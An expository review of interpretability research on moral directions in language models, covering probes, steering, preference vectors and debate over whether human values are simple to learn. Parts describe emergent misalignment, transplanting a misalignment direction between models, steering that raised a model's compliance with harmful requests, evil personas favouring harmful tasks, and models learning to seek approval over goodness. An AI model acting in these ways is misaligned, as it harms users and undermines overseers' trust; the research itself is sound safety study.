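Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, also used the same procedure for moral and non-moral concepts. They computed mean-difference directions for moral, grammatical and economic value, then wrote 17 sentences about acts from very bad to very good, each in four versions with different numbers of grammatical errors. People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost uncorrelated (0.05). In Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation between the sentences' scores along the moral and grammatical directions was 0.75 at the layer where it was highest.

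The model's own grammar ratings also varied with morality. On a scale from −10 to 10, it gave −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop and 9.29 to one about paying for clean water in villages. Larger commercial models rated grammar almost independently of morality, but many still gave lower prices to objects in sentences about wrongdoing.

These correlations are not comparable with the cosine of 0.26, because two directions at right angles can still give correlated scores if the activations vary along both at once. As a control, Cho and colleagues scored animals by size, US states by temperature and weather by wetness, and found no significant correlation with any value direction. The overlap therefore seems to involve evaluation, not just any scale from low to high. In further analyses, sentiment did not explain the link between moral and economic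 value, which is some evidence against a purely emotional explanation.

Morality did stand out in one respect. Moral content affected scores for grammar and price, while grammar and price had little effect on moral scores. But the acts included donating a kidney to a stranger and selling fake cancer drugs, which are much further from the ordinary than a few grammatical errors. Milder acts might not have produced this asymmetry.

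### What would a fairer comparison look like?

Some similarity among the moral directions is unsurprising, because care, fairness and loyalty all belong to morality. Tense, topic and sentiment share no such domain, and the probes for them found directions at nearly right angles to each other. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) gives a theoretical reason why this happens with unrelated concepts.

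Concepts within other domains also have similar directions. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports cosines of 0.99 between "afraid" and "scared" and 0.97 between "compassionate" and "empathetic". These pairs are near-synonyms, unlike care and loyalty, but the whole set of 171 emotions also has structure. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports that in six Gemma 2 models, 27 to 32 percent of the variation among emotion directions lay along one component, which tracked how pleasant the emotion is.

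Probe directions for different kinds of harm can be even more similar. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025), a single component accounted for at least 95 percent of the directions' squared length at nearly every layer. If the directions have similar lengths, their mean cosine is about 0.94 or more. By comparison, the six moral foundations' cosine of 0.26 is not high for related concepts.

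This kind of structure may not need a special mechanism. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) used word co-occurrence statistics to compute directions for broad concepts and their subtypes, such as animals and birds. These directions had the same qualitative geometry as directions from a language model. Running the six foundations through a model of word co-occurrence would show whether they have a common component there too.

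A fairer experiment would compare six moral categories with six categories from each of several other domains. One domain could be unpleasant emotions without wrongdoing, with pairs such as "The landslide terrified the woman" and "The landslide delayed the woman". Including pleasant emotions too could produce negative cosines that cancel positive ones in the average. Another domain could be branches of law described in unemotional language, with pairs such as "The lawyer drafted a lease" and "The lawyer drafted a letter". Breaches of etiquette, like the conventional violations Yu and colleagues used, would test bad behavior that isn't immoral.

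Each direction should be computed twice, from different sentences by different writers, so that the researcher can measure how similar a concept's direction is to itself. People should rate all the sentences for emotional intensity. The possible explanations then make different predictions, shown here in idealized form:

| Source of the common component | Among moral categories | Among branches of law | Between moral categories and emotions |
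|---|---|---|---|
| Belonging to one domain | about 0.26 | similar | near 0 |
| Emotional charge | about 0.26 | near 0 | similar |
| Morality itself | about 0.26 | near 0 | near 0 |

The answer could be a mixture. Comparing the moral categories with only one domain, such as law, would not be enough, because that domain might happen to be unusually diverse. With 19 other domains, the probability that the moral categories would have the highest mean cosine by chance would be 1 in 20.

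### Probes of legal principles

A 2026 experiment probed models for legal concepts, though with a different design. A researcher selected 49 landmark US Supreme Court cases and had Claude Opus 4.5 score, from 0 to 1, how much each of five principles drove the Court's opinion. The principles were free expression, equal protection, due process, federalism, and privacy and liberty. The researcher then gave open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters the facts of each case and a question about how the Court should rule. For every layer, the researcher trained a linear regression to predict the scores from the last token's activation and tested it on held-out cases.

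As a control, the researcher shuffled the scores among the cases and repeated the analysis many times. For every instruction-tuned model except Qwen2.5-32B, the real scores gave better predictions than the shuffled ones in more than 99 percent of the shuffles. In the base models, which had no instruction tuning, the real scores did not consistently beat the shuffled ones.

Moral foundations were perfectly decodable in a base model with about one billion parameters, but that task was very different from the legal regressions, so the comparison doesn't show that morality is special. A foundation probe only has to separate short sentences from matched neutral ones. The legal regressions had to predict graded scores for long texts that differ in many other ways, with no matched pairs to cancel those differences.

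The prompt may also have put base models at a disadvantage. It ended with a question, and a base model is probably less likely than an instruction-tuned one to gather information about the case there, so the information may have been available at other tokens. The instruction-tuned models may also have recalled the actual rulings, since the cases include famous ones such as *Roe v. Wade*.

The legal result counts against the idea that a probe can read every meaningful distinction from any model, but it does not show that legal principles are harder to decode than moral ones. To test that, a researcher would have to run the same regressions on 49 long moral cases, scored for how much care, fairness or loyalty mattered in each.

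## Does the model use its moral direction?

Pushing a language model's activations along a moral direction changes its output, but the effect is often less specific than the direction's name suggests. In one experiment, directions for two rival moral theories changed the models' answers in nearly the same way. The strongest evidence that a model uses such a direction concerns its preferences among tasks, from math problems to harmful requests, rather than morality specifically.

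### Decodable but unused

Each later part of a model reads an activation h through its own weights. If a neuron has the weight vector r, adding a vector v to the activation changes the neuron's weighted sum by

r·(h + v) − r·h = r·v,

which is zero when v is at right angles to r. If v is at right angles to the weights of everything that reads the activation, moving along v has no effect on the output. A probe has weights of its own, so it can still read the information stored there.

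In the invented example from the first section, the first coordinate separates moral from neutral sentences and the second tracks the topic. If the later layers used only the second coordinate, a moral probe would still classify all four sentences correctly. But moving "She greeted the woman" from (1, 1) to (3, 1), the position of "She betrayed the woman", would not change the model's output.

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, found a real case in small transformers that they trained to write numbers in other bases. The input is a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and the answer is

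⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and mod means taking the remainder. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the quotient 255/16 rounds down to 15, and the remainder after dividing 15 by 16 is 15. Three models with different random starting weights answered 99.83 percent of held-out problems correctly on average.

The formula suggests that a model might first compute B^D and then the quotient N/B^D. Linear probes seemed to confirm this. At the token for D, they predicted B^D with an R² of 1.00 and the quotient with an R² of 0.96. A linear regression on N, B and D themselves reached 0.25 and 0.50. However, probes could also decode much of this information from untrained copies of the models.

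To find out what the output positions take from the D token, Darade and Thorat replaced what attention carries from it to those positions with the values from a second problem. When the two problems differed only in N or only in B, the models still gave the original answer every time. Their answers should have changed if they were using the quotient stored at the D token. When only D differed, they gave the second problem's answer 99.84 percent of the time. The output positions therefore take only the requested digit position from this token, although a probe can read the quotient there almost perfectly.

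The experiment covers one route through a small arithmetic model. A similar test for moral judgment would be hard to design, because no formula specifies which intermediate quantities a model should compute. Still, a probe can succeed at one token even if the model doesn't use the information it decodes there.

### Steerable but not decodable

The reverse also happens. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) studied function vectors, which are directions for a task such as giving a word's opposite. A function vector is the average activation for demonstrations of the task minus the average for prompts without demonstrations. Adding it to a new prompt's activations can make the model perform the task.

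Nadaf then used the logit lens to check whether the right answer was readable without steering. The logit lens applies the model's own output layer to an activation from an earlier layer, and the answer counts as readable if it is among the ten highest-scoring tokens. The study covered 12 tasks and six models, or 72 combinations. In ten of them, steering produced the right answer more than 10 percent of the time, but the answer was readable no more than 10 percent of the time at any layer. The opposite, a readable answer without successful steering, occurred in only three combinations.

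The logit lens is a single fixed readout, and a small nonlinear probe recovered the answer in five of the ten cases. In the other five, no decoder Nadaf tried recovered it. This is probably because a function vector selects the task and later layers then compute the answer. Steering worked best in layers 2 to 8, while answers became readable only around layers 28 to 32.

### How steering and removal tests work

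To steer a model, a researcher adds a multiple of a direction v to the activation:

h → h + αv,

where α sets the strength. To remove a direction of length one, the researcher subtracts the activation's component along it:

h → h − (h·v)v.

Steering tests whether the direction is enough to change the output. Removal tests whether the concept survives without the direction. The researcher can check this by training a new probe on the remaining activations or by looking at the model's output.

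The invented sentences show why it matters which direction is removed. Removing the mean difference (1, 0) leaves only the second coordinate, which is 1 and 2 in both classes, so no classifier can tell the moral sentences from the neutral ones. Removing the trained probe's direction (0.71, −0.71) leaves only the sum of the coordinates, which is 4 and 6 for the moral sentences and 2 and 4 for the neutral ones. A threshold of 3 still classifies three of the four sentences correctly.

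The 2023 LessWrong post *evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset* reported something similar with real data. It tested Llama-2-7b-chat on the ETHICS pairs in which one scenario is more pleasant than the other. Logistic regression identified the more pleasant scenario best, with about 83 percent accuracy. The difference between the activations for "Love" and "Hate" reached about 78 percent without any training data. Even random directions reached about 60 percent after the researchers chose which end of each counted as pleasant.

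The ranking changed when the researchers steered the model. They had it continue scenario openings and measured the sentiment of the result. When a scenario began with somebody searching the couch cushions, the person found a $20 bill under positive steering and crumpled receipts under negative steering. Most directions worked in the middle layers, but in later layers logistic regression did much worse than the others. Removing the logistic regression direction also left pleasantness about as decodable as before, while removing the mean difference erased it about as well as LEACE, a method designed for erasing concepts.

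The post concludes that logistic regression relied on spurious correlations, which help classify this dataset but do not affect the model's later layers. That may be right, but poor steering does not establish it. In the invented example, the probe's direction is the worse one for steering and removal even though the probe's correction for topic is legitimate. Training on labels is not the problem either, since the mean difference also uses labels. Whether or not the correlations were spurious, 83 percent accuracy was not evidence that the model used the probe's direction.

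A successful steering test needs several comparisons, including one with random vectors of the same length, because any sufficiently large push disturbs a model. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, found that random vectors lowered the utilitarian content of a model's answers more than the Kantian content. Someone who tested only a Kantian direction could mistake this shift for an effect of that direction.

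The researcher should also check that steering does not change unrelated behavior, as the intervention sense of linear representation requires. The *SteeringSafety* benchmark (2025) tests five steering methods for such side effects.

The effects of moral directions can also be compared with those of directions for other concepts. For example, Yu and colleagues changed models' answers to moral questionnaires by adding moral foundation directions. This result is less remarkable if directions for ordinary concepts often change a model's output too.

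### How well ordinary concepts steer

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, tested 500 concepts in the two- and nine-billion-parameter Gemma-2 models. The concepts came from automatically generated descriptions of the models' features. For each concept, the researchers computed directions in several ways from 144 training examples, then used them to steer the model's responses to ordinary instructions.

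Another language model rated each response 0, 1 or 2 on three points: whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings,

3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c),

which counts as 0 if any rating is 0. The table gives averages over both models and two layers in each.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
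| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Direction trained for detection and steering together | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

Mean differences and probes detected the concepts equally well. Mean differences steered more than twice as well as probes, but both steered poorly. Mean differences had an average steering score of 0.239, and the smallest possible score above 0 is 1, so at most 24 percent of the responses steered with them contained the concept and were also relevant and fluent. For probe directions, the limit is 10 percent. With every method, stronger steering made responses follow the instruction less well.

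These averages do not show which concepts can be steered. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) tested this on 25 families of simple completion tasks, each with two possible types of answer and about 22 items of each type. Billa computed the mean difference in activations between prompts with one type of answer and prompts with the other, added it to the activations of the second group, and measured how much the probability of the first type of answer rose.

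The results varied widely. In Llama-3.1-8B, a direction for continents raised the probability of the target answer by 77 percentage points. Directions for whether a number is odd or even typically raised it by less than one point. In a series of Pythia models, the number of steerable families rose from 5 of 23 at 160 million parameters to 9 of 23 at 6.9 billion, with little change above 2.8 billion.

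Probe accuracy did not predict these differences between layers. In Gemma-2-2B, a trained probe was more than 93 percent accurate at every layer, but steering at early layers had no effect. The accuracy of the logit lens was a better predictor. Across 24 families, its accuracy at the best layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect, depending on the model.

The choice of layer also mattered in a version of OLMo-2 1B trained to follow instructions. Adding a direction for "Paris" at layer 13 made the model name Paris as the capital of England, but adding it at layer 8, the middle of the network, had no effect. A null result at one layer is therefore weak evidence that a model does not use a concept.

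Billa's steering worked only where the logit lens could decode the answer, while Nadaf's often worked many layers before that point. This is probably because Billa's directions push toward a particular word, so the output layer must be able to decode them, whereas Nadaf's select a task that later layers carry out. A direction that changes how a model reasons about a moral case may be more like Nadaf's. If so, the logit lens would be a poor guide to whether steering with it works.

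Steering is a harder test than decoding. Probes did well on most tasks in the survey by Kantamneni and colleagues, while fewer than half of Billa's families were steerable even in the largest Pythia model. Successful steering is therefore better evidence that a model uses its moral direction than decoding alone. But directions for continents can also steer models, so successful steering does not set morality apart from other concepts.

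### Steering toward a moral theory

Probes for moral theories have the same weaknesses as other moral probes. *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan, 2026) tested probes for deontology, utilitarianism, virtue, justice and commonsense morality in six models. The probes transferred unevenly between categories. Those for deontology partly worked on scenarios about virtue, while those for commonsense morality failed on justice. The probes also relied partly on surface features of the benchmark's templates.

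A larger study, *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* (ICML 2026), compared six moral systems in 13 open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each system had its own direction, but all the directions lay in a shared low-dimensional subspace, which the study associates with endorsement. The study also went beyond probing to intervene on these directions. One system's direction could partly substitute for another's, and how well this worked depended on which system's direction was replaced. The subspace was already present in models without instruction tuning.

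Two directions can therefore differ geometrically and still have similar effects. In this study, moral steering changed the strength of a model's endorsements about as much as it changed which moral system the model emphasized. A researcher who measured only one of these effects could easily misread the result.

Xu and Sun designed a test for this problem. They compared Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, with utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. For each theory, they averaged the change in activations between a neutral instruction and one that asked the model to apply that theory. They then added the resulting vectors to the activations of three models with seven to nine billion parameters while the models discussed moral dilemmas.

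Another language model scored every answer from 0 to 1 for how far it applied each theory. The important quantity is selectivity:

selectivity = change in the target theory's score − change in the rival theory's score.

In the main experiment, the Kantian and utilitarian vectors moved both scores in the same way. The upper limit of the estimates for their average selectivity was below 0.06 in every model, whereas asking for one theory gave a selectivity between 0.75 and 1. At the higher strength, between a twentieth and a third of the answers were identical word for word, whichever vector the researchers added.

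The geometry explains much of this. Xu and Sun wrote the Kantian vector as s + d and the utilitarian vector as s − d, where s is their shared part and d is the difference. The d part made up only 5 to 8 percent of each vector's squared length, which for vectors of equal length corresponds to a cosine between 0.84 and 0.90.

The shared part resembles the change produced by an instruction to apply an unnamed ethical framework. It also has a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with the part shared by requests for an economic and a legal perspective. It may therefore represent a request to argue from some framework rather than moral approval or a particular moral value.

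A comparison with random vectors can miss a lack of selectivity. During development, three of the settings Xu and Sun tried had near-zero selectivity but still passed a test that included beating random vectors. A comparison with the rival theory's vector exposed the problem.

The method can separate other pairs. Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone each moved answers toward their own tone, and at the higher of two strengths they were 25 to 40 percent as selective as prompting. The part that distinguishes the two moral theories, added alone and at greater strength, also reached 25 to 40 percent before the answers deteriorated too much. The models therefore have some usable information about which theory applies, but a steering vector built in the usual way mostly captures something else.

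Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026), in *Where Paths Split*, report finer control over the two theories. They build their directions by contrasting the theories with each other rather than with a neutral instruction, and they intervene where the pathways for the theories diverge. This is compatible with the finding of Xu and Sun that the vectors were interchangeable only when they built each one from a neutral comparison.

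Xu and Sun's main experiment used only eight dilemmas, though 24 more gave the same result for one type of vector. The two language models that scored the answers agreed only weakly on how Kantian the answers were. But the identical answers do not depend on any scoring, and they are hard to reconcile with separate controls for the two theories.

### A direction for what the model prefers

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) provides the most thorough evidence for an evaluative direction. The paper calls a representation evaluative if it encodes how favorable something is to the model in its current context, and descriptive if it encodes a property of the thing itself. For ice cream, "good" is evaluative and "cold" is descriptive.

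The researchers offered Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks and recorded which one each model chose to complete. They used these choices to estimate a utility for each task, which is higher the more often the model chose that task over others. They trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from the activation at the end of each task prompt. The 6,000 tasks included ordinary chat requests, math problems and harmful requests.

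The probe's predictions for new tasks correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. For a topic absent from its training data, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87. Probes trained on a separate text encoder did worse, which suggests that the model's activations contain more than the task's content.

Predicting a model's choices from a direction isn't enough to show that the direction is evaluative, because a model's preferences usually correlate with descriptive features. If a model tends to choose math tasks and avoid harmful requests, a probe that detects these two topics will predict many of its choices. To test whether the probe tracks preference or topic, researchers can keep the task fixed and change what the model prefers.

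Gilg and colleagues gave the model instructions such as "you adore cheese". For tasks about cheese, the change in the probe's score correlated with the change in the model's choices at about 0.95. They also gave the model a ten-sentence biography and changed only the sentence about the person's interests. In Gemma, the probe ranked the related task first among 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons between liking and disliking it.

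A descriptive probe might still pass these tests by detecting that the instruction and the task mention the same subject. Harder cases set two preferences against each other. In one, the model was told that it loves cheese but finds math tedious, and was given a math problem about cheese. Such instructions don't specify which preference should prevail, but changes in the probe's output still tracked the model's choices, with a correlation of 0.88.

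The most striking test used an evil persona. By default, the probe in Gemma scored harmful responses 4.52 points lower than harmless ones, but under the evil persona it scored them 1.15 points higher. On the same conversations, the text encoder's probe scored harmful responses lower in both cases. The reversal occurred only in Gemma, and only when the probe was applied to the activation at the end of the response. In Qwen, the gap narrowed but did not reverse.

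For the causal test, the researchers added the preference vector to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of the other. A vector 6 percent as long as a typical activation made Gemma choose the first task about 99 percent of the time. Reversing the vector reduced this to about 1 percent, and random vectors of the same length had no effect. Steering produced no comparable change in Qwen, even though the probe predicted Qwen's choices better than Gemma's.

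The vector also worked across personas, though imperfectly. The evil persona's utilities correlated at −0.15 with the default assistant's. A probe trained only on the assistant still predicted the evil persona's utilities with a correlation of 0.24, so it was not just tracking the assistant's preferences. Steering changed the choices of all six prompted personas. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* described the representation as "largely shared across personas" in its ICML abstract, but the later version claims only that some preference information transfers. In Qwen, almost nothing transferred between the default assistant and a sadistic persona created by further training.

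### Moral values or preferences in general?

The evidence for the preference vector goes well beyond decodability. In Gemma, the vector predicts choices, follows changes in preference, and changes choices when researchers add it to the model's activations. But it covers preferences in general, including those among tasks about cheese, and it also separates true statements from false ones by 1.9 standard deviations. Adding it raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 65 percent.

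The scores are related to morality through the default assistant's preferences. The assistant tends to avoid harmful tasks, so these tasks get low scores. Under the evil persona, they get higher scores. If the direction represented wrongness itself, the scores would not change in this way, because a persona does not affect whether an act is wrong.

Researchers could use the same test to find out what a moral direction represents, by keeping an act fixed, such as stealing from a neighbor, and switching between the default assistant and the evil persona. The direction's score for the theft should stay about the same if it represents what most people condemn, and change with the persona if it represents what the model currently favors. A model could have both kinds of direction, and its representation of what people condemn need not determine what it chooses.

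## Does a moral direction show that human values are simple to learn?

A moral direction is weak evidence that human values are simple, because a model would probably have one even if those values were complex. It is better evidence that a few labeled examples can single out a moral concept the model has already learned.

### The argument from a small subspace

The argument comes from the discussion of *value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck*, a LessWrong post that Gunnar_Zarncke published in January 2026. The post is about inferring what people want from what they do. Suppose a person's reward in any situation is a weighted sum of k features, such as speed and safety for a driver, and a learner has to find the weights. A formula by Abbeel and Ng gives a sufficient number of demonstrations:

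m = 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ).

Here ε is the tolerated error, δ is the probability of exceeding it, and γ sets how far ahead the person plans. With the post's long-horizon values (ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05, γ = 0.99), the formula gives about 21 billion demonstrations for a thousand features and 120 million for ten. Zarncke concludes that AI systems can learn human values only because evolution compressed human motivation into a few bottlenecks.

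The formula guarantees only that these numbers of demonstrations are enough, but the post treats them as the numbers a learner needs. A better method might need far fewer, so the calculation does not show that complex values would be unlearnable. The formula also assumes that the learner can already measure all k features. If one of them were "treats people fairly", most of the difficulty would be in measuring it, which k would not reflect.

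The comment quoted in the first section is a reply to this post. The commenter inferred from emergent misalignment (general misbehavior after training on a narrow bad task) that morality occupies a very small subspace. The commenter also hoped for the reverse effect, that training a model to be good in many ways makes it good in others.

The observations behind this argument are solid. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* reports a direction that misaligns a chat model when added and realigns a misaligned model when removed. A direction from one misaligned model also worked on others trained on different data. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) moved such a direction into a model that shared only its pretraining with the source and measured a misalignment rate of 2.83 percent. They also found that whether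 harmful training uses the direction depends on the training method.

### One direction for "elephant"

Another commenter objected that these results concern models that have already learned what goodness is. An activation's position along the direction indicates how good or bad something is by the model's learned standards, but the direction's numbers do not describe those standards. The commenter guessed that models also have only one or a few directions for "elephant", and pointed out that nobody could explain elephants to an alien who had never heard of them by sending a single 16-bit number.

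The relative sizes of the direction and the network support the objection. Computing a text's score, v·h, requires both the direction v and the network that produces the activation h. In OLMo-2 1B, v has 2,048 entries, or 32,768 bits at 16 bits each. The network has more than a billion parameters, or over 16 billion bits at the same precision, so the direction is at most about two millionths of the total.

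The transplant by Drake and Eberstadt is consistent with this view, because the receiving model had the same pretraining as the source. An unrelated model would have learned its own coordinates, so the same list of numbers would probably be meaningless in it.

"Simple" can refer to the number of dimensions, to description length (the number of bits needed to specify a concept to a learner who lacks it), or to the number of labels needed to find a concept in a model that has it. The table gives all three for a concept with one direction in OLMo-2 1B.

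| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Dimensions | 1 |
| Bits to specify the direction to someone who has the model | at most 32,768 |
| Bits to specify the concept to a learner who lacks it | unknown, but no more than the model and the direction together |
| Labels to find the direction | 64 were enough for the moral foundations, tense and topic |

These figures would be the same for goodness, elephants and grammatical tense. A moral direction therefore shows that one number can express a rough moral score, but it hardly limits the description length of morality.

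### Is the concept small because the model is small?

The commenter who had cited emergent misalignment conceded much of this and now argued that the direction only measures the degree of goodness, while the concept itself lies in the weights that the direction activates, which encode how goodness relates to everything else the model has learned. The commenter argued that these weights still cannot take up much space, because a model with eight billion parameters fits in 8 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter and has to represent a great deal besides morality.

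This bound holds for whatever approximation of goodness the model has learned, but it is very loose. Eight gigabytes of plain text is more than a billion words, so values could be far more complex than any law code and still fit. The same bound applies to what the model has learned about elephants, French and organic chemistry, so it gives no reason to think that values are simpler than those.

The commenter suggested measuring the fraction of the weights that deal with goodness. That would give a tighter bound, but someone would have to decide which weights to count. Judging whether an act is wrong takes some grasp of pain, promises, ownership and intention. A description of goodness that includes these concepts is long, and one that leaves them out may be short but only works for a learner who already understands them. Similarly, an elephant is easy to describe to someone who already knows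 what an animal and a trunk are.

Another reply in the discussion accepted that each dimension could have a long, but not arbitrarily long, description, and mentioned an estimate of thousands of lines of pseudocode for the brain's innate steering system. Five thousand lines of 40 characters would be 200 kilobytes, or 1/40,000 of 8 gigabytes. But a further comment pointed out that the length of an innate reward function does not limit the length of a person's eventual values, which also depend on a lifetime of experience. It added that human values are not particularly simple, just not so large that they use up the brain's spare capacity.

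Human values could still have a short description. One commenter asked whether the actions ethics prescribes might be hard to tell apart from those some version of decision theory prescribes. If so, an alien who knew that theory would need to learn only the particular tastes of the human community. A moral direction is no evidence that values are this simple, because a model could have one either way.

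### Would a few components explain most moral variation?

Based on the revised argument, the commenter also expects that in a principal component analysis of how people judge possible actions, a few components, perhaps fewer than ten, would explain most of the variation. The first would be the general good–evil direction, and later ones would capture subtler disagreements about what is good.

Existing results do not settle this. In Reblitz-Richardson's work, the leading component accounted for 39 percent of the six moral foundation directions. If all pairs of those directions had the average cosine of 0.26, each of the other five components would account for about 12 percent, and reaching 95 percent would take all six. But six directions can never need ten components, so testing the prediction requires many more moral categories. For subtypes of harm, one component accounted for at least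 95 percent, which suggests the answer depends heavily on which concepts the researchers include.

Even if the prediction is correct, explained variance is a poor guide to importance. Suppose consent determines the verdict in one of every hundred scenarios and is irrelevant in the rest. It would contribute only about 1 percent of the variance, and a summary that keeps 95 percent could omit it. Similarly, in *Alignment is Localized*, which Zarncke's post quotes, four components with about 15 percent of the variance reproduced nearly the full effect of preference training.

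In *Thousand-dimensional structure* (2026), David Africa and Geoffrey Irving of the research organization Resolution consider low-dimensional structure good news, because developers would have far fewer than a trillion numbers to get right. But they reject the idea of a single good–evil dimension, in models or in life. They hope to find structure with roughly a thousand dimensions, a figure that is a research target rather than a measurement. However many dimensions there are, each could be as hard to describe as the concept "elephant".

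### How much should a direction change anyone's mind?

Bayes' rule makes the baseline problem explicit. To update on an observation, we multiply the prior odds by the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(observation if values are simple) / P(observation if values are not simple).

Suppose researchers would find a moral direction with probability 0.99 if human values were simple to learn and 0.95 if they were not. These figures are illustrative, but the second has to be high because probes find directions for most concepts that researchers test. Finding a direction is then only 0.99/0.95 = 1.04 times as likely if values are simple, so it raises a starting probability of 50 percent that they are simple to 0.99/(0.99 + 0.95), or about 51 percent. Reaching 90 percent would take 54 independent results of this kind, and probes of similar models on similar sentences are far from independent.

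A high score is a little more informative than the existence of a direction. In the survey by Kantamneni and colleagues, 32 of 46 distinctions (about 70 percent) reached an AUC of at least 0.95. If complex values would reach that score with probability 0.7 and simple ones with probability 0.8, reaching it would raise the probability that values are simple from 50 to 53 percent. But everyday morality scored 0.833 in that survey, and on the same assumptions, missing the threshold lowers the probability from 50 to 40 percent. That is weak evidence too, since ambiguous labels or a badly chosen token can also lower a score.

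Some other observations would have larger ratios. The probabilities in this table are again illustrative.

| Observation | If simple | If not simple | Ratio | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A probe finds a moral direction | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 51% |
| Moral concepts need fewer labels than most matched non-moral ones | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 67% |
| A tiny standalone network matches a large model's moral judgments but not its other judgments | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 83% |

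The most informative test is to train ever smaller networks to imitate the large model's verdicts on varied and difficult cases, and to do the same for a matched set of non-moral concepts. The size of a network that succeeds is a direct upper bound on the description length of what it imitates. The number of labels needed is less informative because it depends on what the large model has already learned.

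Zarncke proposes a test based on labels. If values have about ten dimensions, predictions of people's choices between pairs of options should improve little after about 150 comparisons. Such a plateau would show that only a few weights remain to be learned once the features are available. A learner with good visual features would probably also plateau quickly when ranking photographs by how much they look like elephants.

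Models fine-tuned on a narrow bad behavior usually become misaligned more generally. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) found that a model can learn only the narrow behavior if training includes an extra penalty, and that this behavior also has a linear representation. The existence of a linear representation therefore does not explain why models usually learn general misalignment. General misalignment achieved lower loss, was more robust to perturbations and had more influence on the model's predictions on pretraining text. This is good evidence that it is the easier solution for a pretrained model. It does not show how many bits a learner without that pretraining would need.

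### Are values simpler than capabilities?

A more ambitious claim is that values are simpler than capabilities, so a model would understand what people want before it could do much damage. Supporting this claim requires comparing the two, and concepts related to capability are also linearly decodable. In the survey by Kantamneni and colleagues, probes did much better on C code and arithmetic answers than on everyday morality. Resolution also cites 2026 work by Jiang and colleagues on an axis that tracks whether a model expects its current strategy to succeed.

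One direction for goodness doesn't show that values are simple to learn, just as this axis for strategic success doesn't show that a few bits are enough to teach a learner which strategies work. Function vectors are an even closer parallel, since they only select a task that the weights already enable the model to do.

A fair comparison would also use the same kind of task in each domain. Recognizing a wrong act is comparable to recognizing an invalid proof or a bug in a program, and acting well over a long project is comparable to completing one competently. Comparing moral recognition with writing proofs would make values look simpler only because recognition is often easier. Researchers could instead probe for "this act is wrong", "this step is invalid" and "this plan will fail", using equal numbers of labels and equally difficult texts, then compare code lengths and the smallest model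 that succeeds at each.

### Pointing to a concept the model already has

People who draw hope from moral directions can give up the claim that human values are simple and keep much of that hope. Developers do not have to specify values from scratch, because they work with models trained on an enormous amount of human writing. A concept that such a model has already learned may be easy to single out, however long its description would be. beren, a LessWrong commenter, argues that human values should already be extremely well represented in a base model, so later training only has to give them priority over other concepts. On this view, the universal success of linear probes is welcome because it means the concept developers want is probably available.

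Learning theory supports the claim about labels. Suppose a model contains H candidate concepts, one of which is the right one, and a learner picks any candidate that agrees with every label. To have a probability of at least 1 − δ that the chosen concept is wrong on no more than a fraction ε of similar cases, it is enough to have

(ln H + ln(1/δ)) / ε labels.

For a million candidate concepts and ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 340 labels. For a trillion, it gives about 610. The formula depends on the number of concepts but not on their complexity. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2026) reports that a similar number of harmless training examples, a few hundred, restored a misaligned model's alignment.

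This is an advantage over having to specify values from scratch, but it applies to other goals too. As beren notes, a model can represent any goal that people can express in language, including maximizing the number of paperclips. A bad goal may therefore be as easy to point to as a good one, and developers have pointed models to bad goals by accident in cases of emergent misalignment.

The formula also permits errors in rare cases. Suppose two candidates, "what people would condemn on reflection" and "what people find upsetting", disagree about one case in a thousand. With 340 randomly chosen labels, there is a 71 percent chance that none of them distinguishes the two. A developer can reduce this risk by deliberately labeling cases where the candidates disagree, if someone can think of them. The risk matters most for a system that searches for high-scoring actions, because the search may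 favor the cases where the chosen concept is wrong.

### Having a concept and acting on it

Training a probe identifies a concept for the researcher but doesn't change what the model does. For the model to pursue good outcomes, its decisions must depend on that concept, and training the model may not make them do so. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues that trained minds come to care, in odd and specific ways, about correlates of the training signal rather than what their developers wanted. A model rewarded for answers that human raters approve of could learn to seek approval even if it understands how approval differs from goodness.

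The preference vector in Gemma shows that a direction can affect a model's choices. It also shows that a model can tell harmful tasks from harmless ones and still prefer the harmful ones under an evil persona. A malicious character can also use knowledge of what people condemn, for example to decide what to conceal.

This gap can sometimes be small. In emergent misalignment, a small amount of training changes a model's behavior across many situations, and Wang et al. reversed the change by training on a few hundred examples. So using training examples to pick out a concept can affect what a model does, as well as what a researcher can read from it. It is still uncertain whether the new behavior would persist in situations unlike those in the tests.

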